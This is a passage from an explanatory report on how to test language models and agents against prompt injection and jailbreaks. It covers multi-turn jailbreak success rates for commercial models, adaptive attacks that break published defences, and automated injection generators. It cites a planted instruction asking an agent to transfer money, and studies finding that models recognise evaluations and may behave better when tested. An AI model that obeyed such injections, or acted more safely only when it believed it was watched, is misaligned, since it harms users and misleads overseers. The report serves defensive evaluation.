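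An earlier re-test by Nasr and colleagues produced more extreme results. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

### Single prompts and whole conversations

Those experiments mostly tested small open models or add-on defences. The largest comparison of commercial models comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits when customers doubt the safety of the models they buy. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The models also faced 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or building up to it gradually.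 The table shows the results for seven of the 15 models.

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
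| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

On single prompts, GPT-5.4 was almost level with Claude Opus 4.5 and far ahead of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. In conversations, however, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and GPT-5.4 came tenth. The single-prompt score had some predictive value, since all five Claude models scored below 4 per cent on single prompts and stayed between 11 and 17 per cent in conversations. But it was a poor guide to any particular model, because the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15.

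An attacker who can send several messages can always stop after the first, so on the same requests they should succeed at least as often as an attacker with one message. Attacks on Amazon's models succeeded less often in conversations, so the two tests probably differed in their material as well as in the number of turns. The rates also have different denominators, since the single-prompt rate is a share of prompts and the conversation rate is a share of attacks, with nearly five attacks in an average conversation. Cisco's team also deliberately included prompts with a high success rate in its collections. The size of a gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much an attacker gains by adapting. The difference in rankings still matters, because a buyer could reasonably have relied on either test.

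Conley and Chang made one much cleaner comparison in the study, running the same tests on Grok 4.1 Fast with and without the setting that makes it reason before it answers. The success rate in conversations was 43.47 per cent with reasoning on and 88.30 per cent with it off. A score for "Grok 4.1 Fast" that left out the setting could therefore be wrong by about 45 points for readers who use the other setting.

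All these figures describe the bare models, without the filters and instructions that a finished product adds. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says these guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it. That is plausible, but the study did not measure the reduction, so the 88 per cent figure for Grok cannot be used as the failure rate of a product built on it.

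### Why good scores fail to carry over

Developers tune defences to the attacks they know. A filter trained on a collection of old injections may learn to recognise those injections rather than to judge whether the agent's next action serves the user, which is what matters. In most uses of machine learning, an overfitted model is still useful on familiar cases. Nasr and colleagues point out that security applications cannot count on this partial benefit, because real attacks will inevitably differ from those in the collection.

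In their June study, He and colleagues measured the effect by training Qwen3-4B in three ways. When trained only on fixed attacks, the model followed 26.0 per cent of the injections in other fixed collections and 50.0 per cent under an adaptive attack. Training it on injections that a program had generated by attacking the model lowered the rates to 4.19 and 17.5 per cent. Their full method, which also teaches the agent to reason about whether each action fits the user's task, lowered them to 2.90 and 7.50 per cent. The last two agents scored nearly the same on the fixed test, but under the adaptive attack one failed on seven of the 40 cases and the other on three.

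Test items can also leak into training by accident, because researchers publish their suites on the web and developers collect training text there. Suppose 200 of the document assistant's 300 test cases have leaked, and the model now resists all of them but still obeys 9 per cent of planted instructions that it has never seen. It fails nine of the other 100 cases, so its measured failure rate is 3 per cent, a third of its true rate on unfamiliar documents. The developer might never find out, because the score is correct for those 300 cases. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says that models overfit to widely distributed tests. Scale makes private tests, so he has an interest in saying this, and he gives no measurement.

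A suite can also contain far fewer distinct attacks than cases. The evidence comes from attack programs that generate training data for defences. In the *PIPETTE* paper, He and colleagues compared two such programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn by trial and error to write injections that work. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75 per cent of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282. The team then retrained the model on each collection and tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo cases, using one fixed and two adaptive attacks that had not generated either collection. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the model copies recorded examples of correct behaviour. The table converts the retrained models' worst rate in each setting into cases.

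| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trial and error | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trial and error | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copied examples | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copied examples | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but two of those differences, both on Llama, were only one and two cases. Such small differences are unsurprising because the two Llama collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections). Only the Qwen3-4B rows compare a large collection with a much smaller one. The smaller one gave a clearly stronger defence with one training method and was worse by a single case with the other. The cases were also unusually hard to defend. *Your AI red team may be finding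 the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the team chose them because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment supports only the modest conclusion that nearly 3,000 extra successful attacks did not reliably improve robustness.

The likely explanation is that the programs repeat themselves. A program that finds a trick that works is rewarded for using it again on the next task. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to wording, which can change while the trick stays the same. To check for repetition, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful injection, condensed the descriptions into a list of techniques, and had a language model rate from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection. If a program kept finding new techniques,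 the rating should have risen as its collection of successful injections grew. RL-Hammer's rating levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two of nine checkpoints. The rating depends on a language model's judgement, and the team presents repetition only as a probable cause of the weaker defence.

The same problem can distort a test score. Suppose 270 of the assistant's 300 test documents use one trick and the other 30 use different ones. A defence that stops only the common trick has an attack success rate of 10 per cent. If the developer adds 100 more rewordings of that trick, the rate drops to 30 in 400, or 7.5 per cent, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Advertising "400 attacks tested" would then be misleading, because the 100 added documents only repeat a trick that the suite already tested.

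Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Simulated settings can contain clues, such as an injection in He and colleagues' paper that asks for 10 dollars to be sent to an account whose number ends in 121212121212. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, while people scored 0.92.

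Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model also changes its behaviour, but the error can then be large. Suppose the document assistant recognises 80 per cent of test cases as tests. It follows planted instructions in 1 per cent of those cases, and in 10 per cent of the cases it takes for real. Its measured rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 per cent, while its rate in an actual office could be close to 10 per cent.

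An adaptive attack in the same simulated office would not solve this, because the model could recognise that test too. Recognition would tend to make the figures for both fixed and adaptive attacks in the June study too low, so it is a poor explanation for the gap between them. A tester can check for the effect by editing the same cases to resemble real traffic and seeing whether the failure rate rises.

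### What fixed suites are still good for

Fixed suites are still very good at catching regressions, which are faults that an update introduces. If version 2.1 of the document assistant fails two of its 300 cases and version 2.2 fails 14 of the same 300, the update almost certainly broke something, even if both figures badly understate what an attacker could do. Conley and Chang recommend holding back a release for review if the success rate of any of the three most effective types of prompt rises by more than 3 points.

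Fixed suites also expose weak defences with little computation. The version of Qwen3-4B that had trained only on fixed attacks failed 26 per cent of the time on other fixed attacks, so its developers could have rejected it without an adaptive test. In the *PIPETTE* experiments, one of the adaptive attacks allowed 248 tries per case, or as many as 9,920 runs of the agent on 40 cases, compared with 40 for a fixed attack. The adaptive attack also needs other models to rewrite the injections and judge the results. It makes sense to start with the fixed suite and run adaptive attacks only on systems that pass it.

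The case for using fixed suites to compare defences is more mixed. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt-injection defences are hard to compare reliably without a unified platform, and they note that many defences first reported as effective later turned out to have limited robustness. A shared fixed suite removes one source of confusion, but anyone who used the fixed scores in the June study to choose among the six defences in the table would have picked PIGuard, which did worst under adaptive attack.

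Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on fixed adversarial tests closely follow a model's general capability, while scores on tests with a changing attacker follow it much less. A newer model may therefore score higher on a fixed test mainly because it is more capable. Comparing successive versions of one product seems safer to me than comparing models of different ability, provided the developer has not trained on the test cases between versions.

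According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing* (Smith, 2026), NIST similarly says in its draft guidance that automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well for dynamic evaluations. It is easy to verify whether the assistant forwarded a contract, but the behaviour of people trying to make it do so is very unstable.

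### Hidden items, fresh items and an adaptive round

The obvious way to prevent leaks is to keep test items secret. MLCommons and Gray Swan already do this with some or all of their items, and NIST now offers it as a public service. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the programme, which began its evaluation period in August 2026 according to its schedule. NIST (2026) set out the programme in a road map the month before. Data providers submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

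AITE launched with only three tests and results for one model, and in its first phase it will accept very few more tests and models. The first tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, so for now the programme addresses leaked data but not resistance to attack. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, though the agency hopes that some generalisation will become possible once there are many datasets.

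Keeping test items secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check hidden items for mistakes, such as the harmless question about dating apps in a set of supposedly harmful prompts, so they have to trust the organisation that keeps them. A tester who sends hidden prompts to a model on the developer's own servers reveals them to the developer. Even a developer who never sees an item can submit 50 slightly different versions of a system and release the one with the best score, which tunes the system to the hidden items by trial and error. Secrecy also doesn't make a collection more varied, so 300 hidden rewordings of one trick still test resistance to only that trick.

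Some testers therefore write new items at intervals, which limits the damage from leaks and lets them add recent attacks. However, this makes scores harder to compare over time. If the owner of a suite replaces all 300 cases and the assistant's failure rate rises from 1 to 4 per cent, either the assistant has become worse or the cases have become harder. The tester can separate the two by running the old version of the assistant on the new cases, if that version still exists. Otherwise they can replace 100 cases at a time and compare versions on the 200 that stay, though those 200 are the most likely to have leaked. Testers may also have to pay experts to write and review new items. FedScoop reports that DualChem, a held-out chemistry test that Scale and NIST's AI centre released in October 2026, has 600 questions that experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. A tester who renewed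 such a test every quarter would have to pay for that work each time.

Neither remedy includes an attacker who responds to the defence, so a claim about such an attacker needs an adaptive round as well as the fixed one. RobustBench allows for this by listing the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. This is harder for language models, because no adaptive attack on them is as dependable as the gradient methods for images. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with human attackers on a selected set of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them and the people, collectively, in all of them. A defence that survives the automated attack may therefore fail against a patient person, and skilled people are expensive and hard to standardise, even with the same attack budget.

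A tester who cannot run adaptive attacks on every case should pick a random subset if they want to estimate the failure rate across the suite. If they pick hard cases instead, because these are more likely to reveal a weakness, they should also run the fixed attacks on those cases and report both failure rates. The June study did not make this comparison, so it does not show how much of its 20-point gap on Qwen3-4B came from adaptation and how much from the choice of cases.

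The document assistant's threat model lets the attacker try up to 100 drafts of each document, so an adaptive round on 30 randomly chosen cases takes up to 3,000 runs, ten times as many as the whole fixed suite. A developer could reasonably run the fixed suite on every update and the adaptive round only before major releases.

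## How much confidence does a run of passed tests give?

Suppose version 2.1 of the document assistant resists the planted instruction in all 300 test documents. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, since a system that fails on one document in a thousand would pass all 300 about 74 per cent of the time. But the developer can use the result to calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be.

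### The zero-failure bound

If the assistant fails on a share *p* of all documents of this kind, and the cases are independent, it passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* at which a clean run had less than a 5 per cent chance, so the highest value left is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 cases, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests.

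The 95 per cent confidence attached to this bound describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, a developer would get a clean run of 300 only about one time in 20. The probability that this assistant's rate is below 1 per cent may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing. For example, a clean run of 300 is about 4.5 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5 per cent as at 1 per cent. Someone who had thought those two rates equally probable, and no others possible, should now think the lower one has a probability of about 82 per cent.

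The developer's pass mark allowed three failures in 300, or 1 per cent. An assistant that fails exactly three meets it, but the upper bound on its true failure rate is about 2.6 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent, the developer needs 299 cases with no failures, 473 with one, or 773 with three.

Ruling out rarer failures takes far more cases. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, calculates that a clean run needs 2,995 cases to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, and 29,956 to rule out 0.01 per cent. The largest of the eight suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 items, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent would pass all of them 12 per cent of the time. Kaur concludes that such suites are large enough to detect common failures but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

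### A hundred attempts at 1 per cent

In the assistant's threat model, the attacker gets 100 drafts. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. To keep the attacker's overall chance below 1 per cent, the success rate per draft would have to be about 0.01 per cent, and to show that, the developer would need to test nearly 30,000 drafts without any of them working.

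The 63 per cent figure depends on every attempt having the same chance of success. An average of 1 per cent could also come from one document in 100 that works every time and 99 that never do. An attacker who picks one of those documents at random and sends it 100 times would then have a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The developer can tell these cases apart only by running each document repeatedly.

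Developers can also extrapolate from their tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then uses the pattern among these probabilities to forecast the risk over a much larger number of queries. This saves the developer from running billions of tests, but the forecast depends on future queries resembling the test queries.

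### Ten paraphrases of 30 templates

Suppose the developer produced the 300 documents by writing 30 templates and paraphrasing each ten times. If the system passes or fails all ten versions of a template together, the suite has only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 3/30, or about 10 per cent.

Paraphrases usually behave somewhat alike rather than identically. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if cases from the same template are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always agree. With *m* cases per template, the effective number of cases is approximately

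*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

For the assistant, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective number of cases from 300 to about 158 and raises the bound to roughly 1.9 per cent. Kaur warns that putting an effective number of cases into the formula for the bound gives only an approximation. A clean run also cannot be used to estimate ρ, because every case has the same result. The developer could estimate ρ from an earlier version that failed more often, or assume the worst and report a bound of 10 per cent.

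Treating related questions as independent greatly understates the uncertainty in some real test suites. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an average, with and without allowing for related questions. Allowing for them made the standard error 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage.

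Several answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, which lists four harmful results among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but counted prompts rather than answers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. Readers cannot work out the rate per answer, which matters more to users, because Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful answers.

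### Random cases and an attacker who searches

These calculations assume that the developer drew the test cases at random from the conditions the claim covers. If the claim covers every document an attacker might send, there is no list to draw from, so the developer writes documents that seem representative. A run of passed tests on one population of documents gives no upper bound on the failure rate in another unless the developer has reason to think the two are alike.

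Kaur compared two well-known test suites of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from ordinary users. The test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. These suites imitate attackers, so this difference is not necessarily a fault. The useful comparison would be with real attack traffic, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of it.

The zero-failure bound assumes random cases, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for documents that make the system fail. The bound limits the average failure rate over random documents, but the attacker's success depends on the worst document they can find.

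A developer can apply the same formula to adaptive attacks if the trials are counted correctly. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 probes, each based on the replies to earlier ones, has run one trial, because the probes are not independent. The assistant's adaptive round of 3,000 runs on 30 random cases therefore provides at most 30 trials. If the attack fails on all 30, the upper bound is about 10 per cent of cases, rather than the 0.1 per cent a developer would get by dividing 3 by 3,000. The bound applies only to that method of attack with that budget.

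A failed attack also means little if the attacker would have failed against a weak system too. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. If it instead succeeds against 85 per cent of safe systems, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe one. The developer can estimate the success rate against unsafe systems by running the same attack on a system known to be vulnerable.

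### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Developers often want to know whether an update improved a system, and finding out usually takes more test cases than bounding one system's failure rate. Kaur estimates that a tester who gives two models separate sets of prompts needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

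Running both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old assistant fails 30 of 300 difficult documents and the new one fails 18:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 268 | 2 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 16 |

The failure rate fell from 10 to 6 per cent. If the developer treats the results as two separate samples, the 95 per cent interval for the improvement runs from −0.3 to 8.3 percentage points, so the update may have done nothing. But much of that uncertainty comes from the chance that one sample was harder than the other, which cannot have happened here because both versions read the same documents.

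In the paired method, which Miller recommends, the developer calculates the difference on each case. It is +1 for the 14 documents that only the old version failed, −1 for the two that only the new version failed, and 0 for the rest. The standard error is

√(variance of the differences / *n*)

This gives an interval from 1.4 to 6.6 points, so the update probably helped. Pairing improves precision most when the same cases are hard for both versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Wang's finding that pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful.

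Clustering can weaken this evidence too. Suppose the 300 documents come from 30 templates, the 14 improvements all come from two of them, and the two new failures come from a third. Miller's formula for clustered pairs adds up the differences within each template, then measures how much those totals vary. The interval now runs from about −2.4 to 10.4 points. Because it includes zero, there is no longer good evidence that the update helps against attacks in general, though it may have stopped two tricks from working.

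Comparing more systems raises the chance of finding a false "significant" difference. Six models form 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 54 per cent. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models, tests it on six models with 1,497 shared questions, and concludes that a ranking needs both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

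### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

The earlier distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy also determines how wide an interval should be. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST issued in February as AI 800-3, defines them as separate quantities that need separate calculations.

Suppose the assistant always behaves the same way on a given document and fails three of the 300. Its failure rate on this suite is then known to be exactly 1 per cent. Its rate on the wider population of similar documents could be as high as 2.6 per cent, because the developer might have picked 300 easy ones. If the assistant's behaviour varies between runs, its rate on the suite is uncertain too, and the uncertainty about its rate on the wider population comes from both that variation and the choice of documents.

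Testers commonly estimate the standard error of a model's accuracy by dividing the standard deviation of its scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, the resulting confidence intervals are valid for generalised accuracy (accuracy on similar questions) but too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence that they differ on similar questions is weak.

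Repeating each question narrows the interval, up to a point. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / *K*) / *n*

Here *K* is the number of answers sampled per question. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, sampling a second answer reduces the total variance by a third, and sampling unlimited answers would reduce it by only two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and reducing that part requires more questions.

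Keller and colleagues propose a generalised linear mixed model, a standard method in other fields. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a correct answer to the chance of a wrong one. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates the distribution's spread from the results. Generalised accuracy is the average chance of a correct answer over that distribution.

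The team tested 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the mixed model gave nearly the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, some of which testers can check against the data.

The method also separates steady failures from erratic ones, which an average score cannot do. The models averaged about 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are valid. On the tables, they answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between questions. On the arguments, they were more likely to get the same question right once and wrong the next time. The second pattern would be more worrying for the assistant, because an attacker could send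 the same document again.

### Ten seeds, ten different certificates

Retraining a model with a different random seed produces a different model. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) measured how much the seed affects the share of images for which a program can prove that no small change to the image alters the model's answer.

They trained ten small image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ten more to recognise frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. Within each group, only the random seed differed. Training stopped once a model reached 99.4 per cent accuracy on the digits or 84 per cent on the Mars photographs. A verification program then spent up to five minutes on each of the first 100 test images, searching for a proof at several sizes of permitted change.

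The ten digit models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But at one size of change, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the Mars models, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness. None gave a confidence interval, and the largest gain was 9.85 points, less than both of those standard deviations. The spread of the Mars models was significantly larger than the second-largest gain, 8.5 points (p = 0.0456), but not significantly larger than the largest gain (p = 0.171).

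The result for the digits is striking, but the comparison with the 11 papers is weaker than it looks. The 11.8-point figure for Mars is the highest of six. The others are between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and five of the 11 gains are larger than any of these. Le and Cao also used ordinary training, whereas the surveyed papers study methods for improving certified robustness, and models trained with those methods may vary less. The study is a good reason to distrust a gain measured on one model per method, but it doesn't show that any particular gain was due to chance.

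A developer might respond by training ten models with different seeds and keeping the best. To see whether this works, Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether models with more proofs on one half also had more on the other. They did for the digits, where the correlation was between 96.6 and 98.9 per cent. For Mars it ranged from 31.1 to 83.4 per cent. With only ten models, a correlation of 31.1 per cent is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive.

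The spread in the Mars result may come more from the small test than from the seeds. If ten models each had an independent 60 per cent chance of a proof on every image, their scores on 100 images would have a standard deviation of 4.9 points by luck alone, close to what Le and Cao usually found. Some images are harder for every model, so luck would produce a somewhat smaller spread in practice, but it could still explain much of the spread they found. A developer who picks the best of ten models should therefore measure its robustness again on images not used to choose it.

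### The same agent, run again

An agent can behave differently from run to run without being retrained. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software problems, ten times in each of 12 configurations. The best of ten identical runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst, depending on the configuration. The agents varied even at temperature 0, which should remove randomness from word choice, because of details such as rounding and how servers group requests. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be noise.

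Average success rates also don't show how consistently an agent solves the same task. One agent in the study solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, a measure called pass@5, and 15.5 per cent in all five, called pass^5. If every task had the same 34.4 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, pass@5 would be about 88 per cent and pass^5 about 0.5 per cent. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks reliably and others almost never, with a large group in between where its results varied by chance. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once but only 12 every time.

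It is unclear whether more capable models are more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, and averaged the scores over tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often equalled or beat larger ones.

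*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports a different result for agents that diagnose the causes of system failures. The share of cases solved in only one or two of three runs fell from at least 32 per cent with a weaker model to no more than 8 per cent with a stronger one. With the weaker model, one agent scored 62, 69 and 76 per cent in three identical runs. The studies' tasks and measures differ too much to settle the question, so developers need to measure consistency on their own tasks.

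Rabanser and colleagues left out adversarial attacks, but refusals of harmful requests also vary when the same prompt is repeated. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5 per cent of the time. The majority is a lenient standard for security, because a model that refuses 19 times and complies once counts as safe on that prompt, while an attacker who can retry needs only one compliant answer.

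*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University researchers, 2026) points out that developers can target failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that move between tasks from run to run. The document assistant's developer could check which kind it has by running the 300 documents ten times each. If three documents succeed in every run and the rest never do, the failure rate is 1 per cent and the developer knows which three to study. If 30 documents succeed once each, the rate is still 1 per cent of runs, but an attacker who can resend a document has at least 30 that will eventually work. Either way, the 3,000 runs cover only 300 documents, so the developer needs new documents to learn more about the ones outside the suite.

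## What do coverage criteria count?

Before writing new test documents, the document assistant's developer has to find out what the existing 300 leave out. Coverage criteria can help. They differ mainly in what they count, such as lines of code, neurons or kinds of input.

### Lines, branches and conditions

Coverage criteria come from ordinary software testing. Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that run at least once during testing, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decision points that occur. Suppose the assistant's code shortens any document of more than 50 pages before the model reads it. A single test with a 60-page document runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100 per cent, but branch coverage is only 50 per cent because no test used a document that skips the shortening step. If a later step needs something that only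 the shortening step creates, the program will crash on every short document, and the developer won't learn this from the test.

Modified condition/decision coverage is stricter, and aviation standards require it for the most critical software. When a decision depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a decision of the form "(first or second) and third". The assistant's output filter might use the same form, sending an email if the recipient is a known contact or the user has approved it, and if there is no attachment. Their four tests then become:

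| Test | Known contact | User approved | No attachment | Email sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 give every condition both values and produce both outcomes. But a faulty filter that checked only for attachments would pass both tests. Test 3 reveals the fault, because that filter would send the email. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the contact, tests 3 and 4 only in the approval, and tests 1 and 4 only in the attachment. The criterion therefore needs four of the eight possible combinations.

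### Why running every line of a network says little

In a neural network, each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The computer runs nearly the same instructions for a photograph of a ship as for one of a deer. The network stores what it has learned in the weights, which are numbers that the code reads.

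*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) showed this for image classifiers, driving models and malware detectors. In most of these systems, a single randomly chosen input reached 100 per cent code coverage while activating fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. Code coverage is still useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the part of the assistant that opens PDFs.

### Neurons above a threshold

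Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* on at least one test) / (all neurons)

The tester chooses the threshold *t*. Here are the outputs of four neurons on two tests:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Test 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first test activates A and C, and the second activates B and C. Neuron D never passes the threshold, so coverage is three out of four, or 75 per cent. Coverage would be 100 per cent with a threshold of 0.25 and 50 per cent with a threshold of 0.75.

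The threshold matters as much in real models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, measured the neuron coverage of the language model Llama-2 on the same test texts at those three thresholds and found 96.6 per cent at 0.25, 60.3 per cent at 0.50 and 37.1 per cent at 0.75. A coverage figure therefore can't be interpreted without its threshold.

Coverage figures from two models may not be comparable, even with the same threshold. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, gives the example of two equally good networks with different activation functions. Sigmoid outputs are always above 0, so with a threshold of 0 a single input covers nearly every neuron. Tanh outputs range from −1 to 1, so the same input covers far fewer.

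*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) treats neuron coverage as a variant of statement coverage. The analogy is loose because, as Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) argue in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, a neuron below the threshold can still influence the answer, unlike a line of code that doesn't run. For example, neuron D in the table outputs 0.3 on the second test, and if the next layer gives it a weight of 20, it adds 6 to a sum there.

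Neuron coverage also ignores which neurons activate together. Pei and colleagues describe a simplified network that separates faces from cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. If the network mistook a clown for a car, random tests would probably never reveal the error, because they rarely include a red nose. But tests with full neuron coverage could miss it too, because a photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would together activate both neurons.

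### Where in its range a neuron has been

A neuron that outputs 0.6 on every test counts the same as one that has produced every value from 0 to 10. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, therefore record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, and divide that range into *k* equal sections. The k-multisection coverage of the network is

(sections that at least one test reaches, added up over all neurons) / (*k* × number of neurons)

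Suppose a neuron's outputs in training ran from 0 to 10, and the tester divides this range into five equal sections. Three tests produce outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5. The first falls in the section from 0 to 2 and the other two in the section from 2 to 4, so the tests cover two of five sections, or 40 per cent. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a stricter definition, in which a neuron counts only when the tests have reached all its sections, so this one would not count.

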